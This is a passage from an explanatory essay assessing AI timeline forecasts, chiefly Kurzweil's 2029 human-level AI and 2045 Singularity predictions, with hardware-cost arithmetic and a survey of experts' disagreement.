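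Some forecasts have also moved later. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, described a very rapid AI takeoff. *Human extinction outlook* (Clark, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the scenario's forecasters had moved their date from late 2027 to mid-2028 at the earliest because progress had been slower than they expected.

A predicted date depends on how the forecast defines the milestone. One forecast discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a 25 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027, defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. In the same discussion, a commenter reports that nothing had changed in their field of knowledge work in 18 months. Both could be right, because the definition concerns what AI is able to do, and employers can take years to adopt a machine that already works.

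Informed people still disagreed widely about the dates in 2026. Altman held that the Singularity had already started, Quiggin wrote of 20 years, and Modis expects no further milestone as important as AI until about 2050. Others doubt an intelligence explosion more than they doubt that machines will reach human-level intelligence. Smith (2026) recalls in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the technologist Ramez Naam had argued in September that no explosion was imminent. Someone who agrees with Naam could still expect human-level machines by 2029, because how capable machines become is a separate question from how quickly they improve themselves.

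None of these opinions establishes the date. The surveys predate the systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, so their median dates are probably too late for such tasks.

### The 2029 date

Kurzweil has stated his 2029 prediction in more than one way. In his books, he predicts that a machine will pass a demanding Turing test by then. Elsewhere he has said that AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do".

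The Turing test version of the prediction looks likely to come true, perhaps even early, since progress is fast and three years remain. Models already seem human to most judges in short conversations, and in October 2025 forecasters thought a machine would probably pass under the much stricter rules of the bet with Kapor.

"Everything that any human being can do" is a far higher standard. It includes repairing an old house, looking after a toddler and learning an unfamiliar job over several months. Progress in robotics could surprise people, as progress in language did, but a machine seems unlikely to meet this standard by the end of 2029.

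If the date holds, it will be partly for reasons that Kurzweil did not foresee. Engineers did not copy the brain, and the hardware was expensive. Kurzweil had measured progress by how much computing power an individual could buy for $1,000, but companies spent billions of dollars on single clusters. He was right that far more computing power would let machines do things that most experts thought were many decades away. Although his critics were often right about the details, they were less accurate than he was about the date.

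### The 2045 date

Kurzweil's original case for 2045 mostly no longer holds. It depended on $1,000 buying 10²⁶ computations per second by then, but at his own doubling time that will not happen until the 2070s.

The predicted change has also shrunk. In 2005, Kurzweil used "the Singularity" to mean a billionfold increase over all human intelligence, and he dated it to 2045. In his 2024 book, he keeps that date but expects people to extend their minds "many millions-fold." If hardware had improved as fast as he predicted, the date for a threshold hundreds of times lower should be earlier.

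Even a millionfold extension would be expensive, because each person would need about 10²² computations per second. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 16 months, this hardware will cost about $1 million in 2045 and will not fall to $1,000 until around 2058. A few rich people could afford it in 2045, if someone had invented a way to connect it to their brains. For everyone else, $1,000 would buy about a thousand times the computing power of one brain.

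A breakthrough in chip design could change these figures. Superintelligent machines might make such a breakthrough, and they might also find a safe way to link brains to computers. So 2045 is not impossible, but it now depends on machines that do not exist yet rather than on a measurable trend.

Minds greater than human could still arrive well before 2045. The Singularity would then be early by Vinge's definition and late by Kurzweil's.
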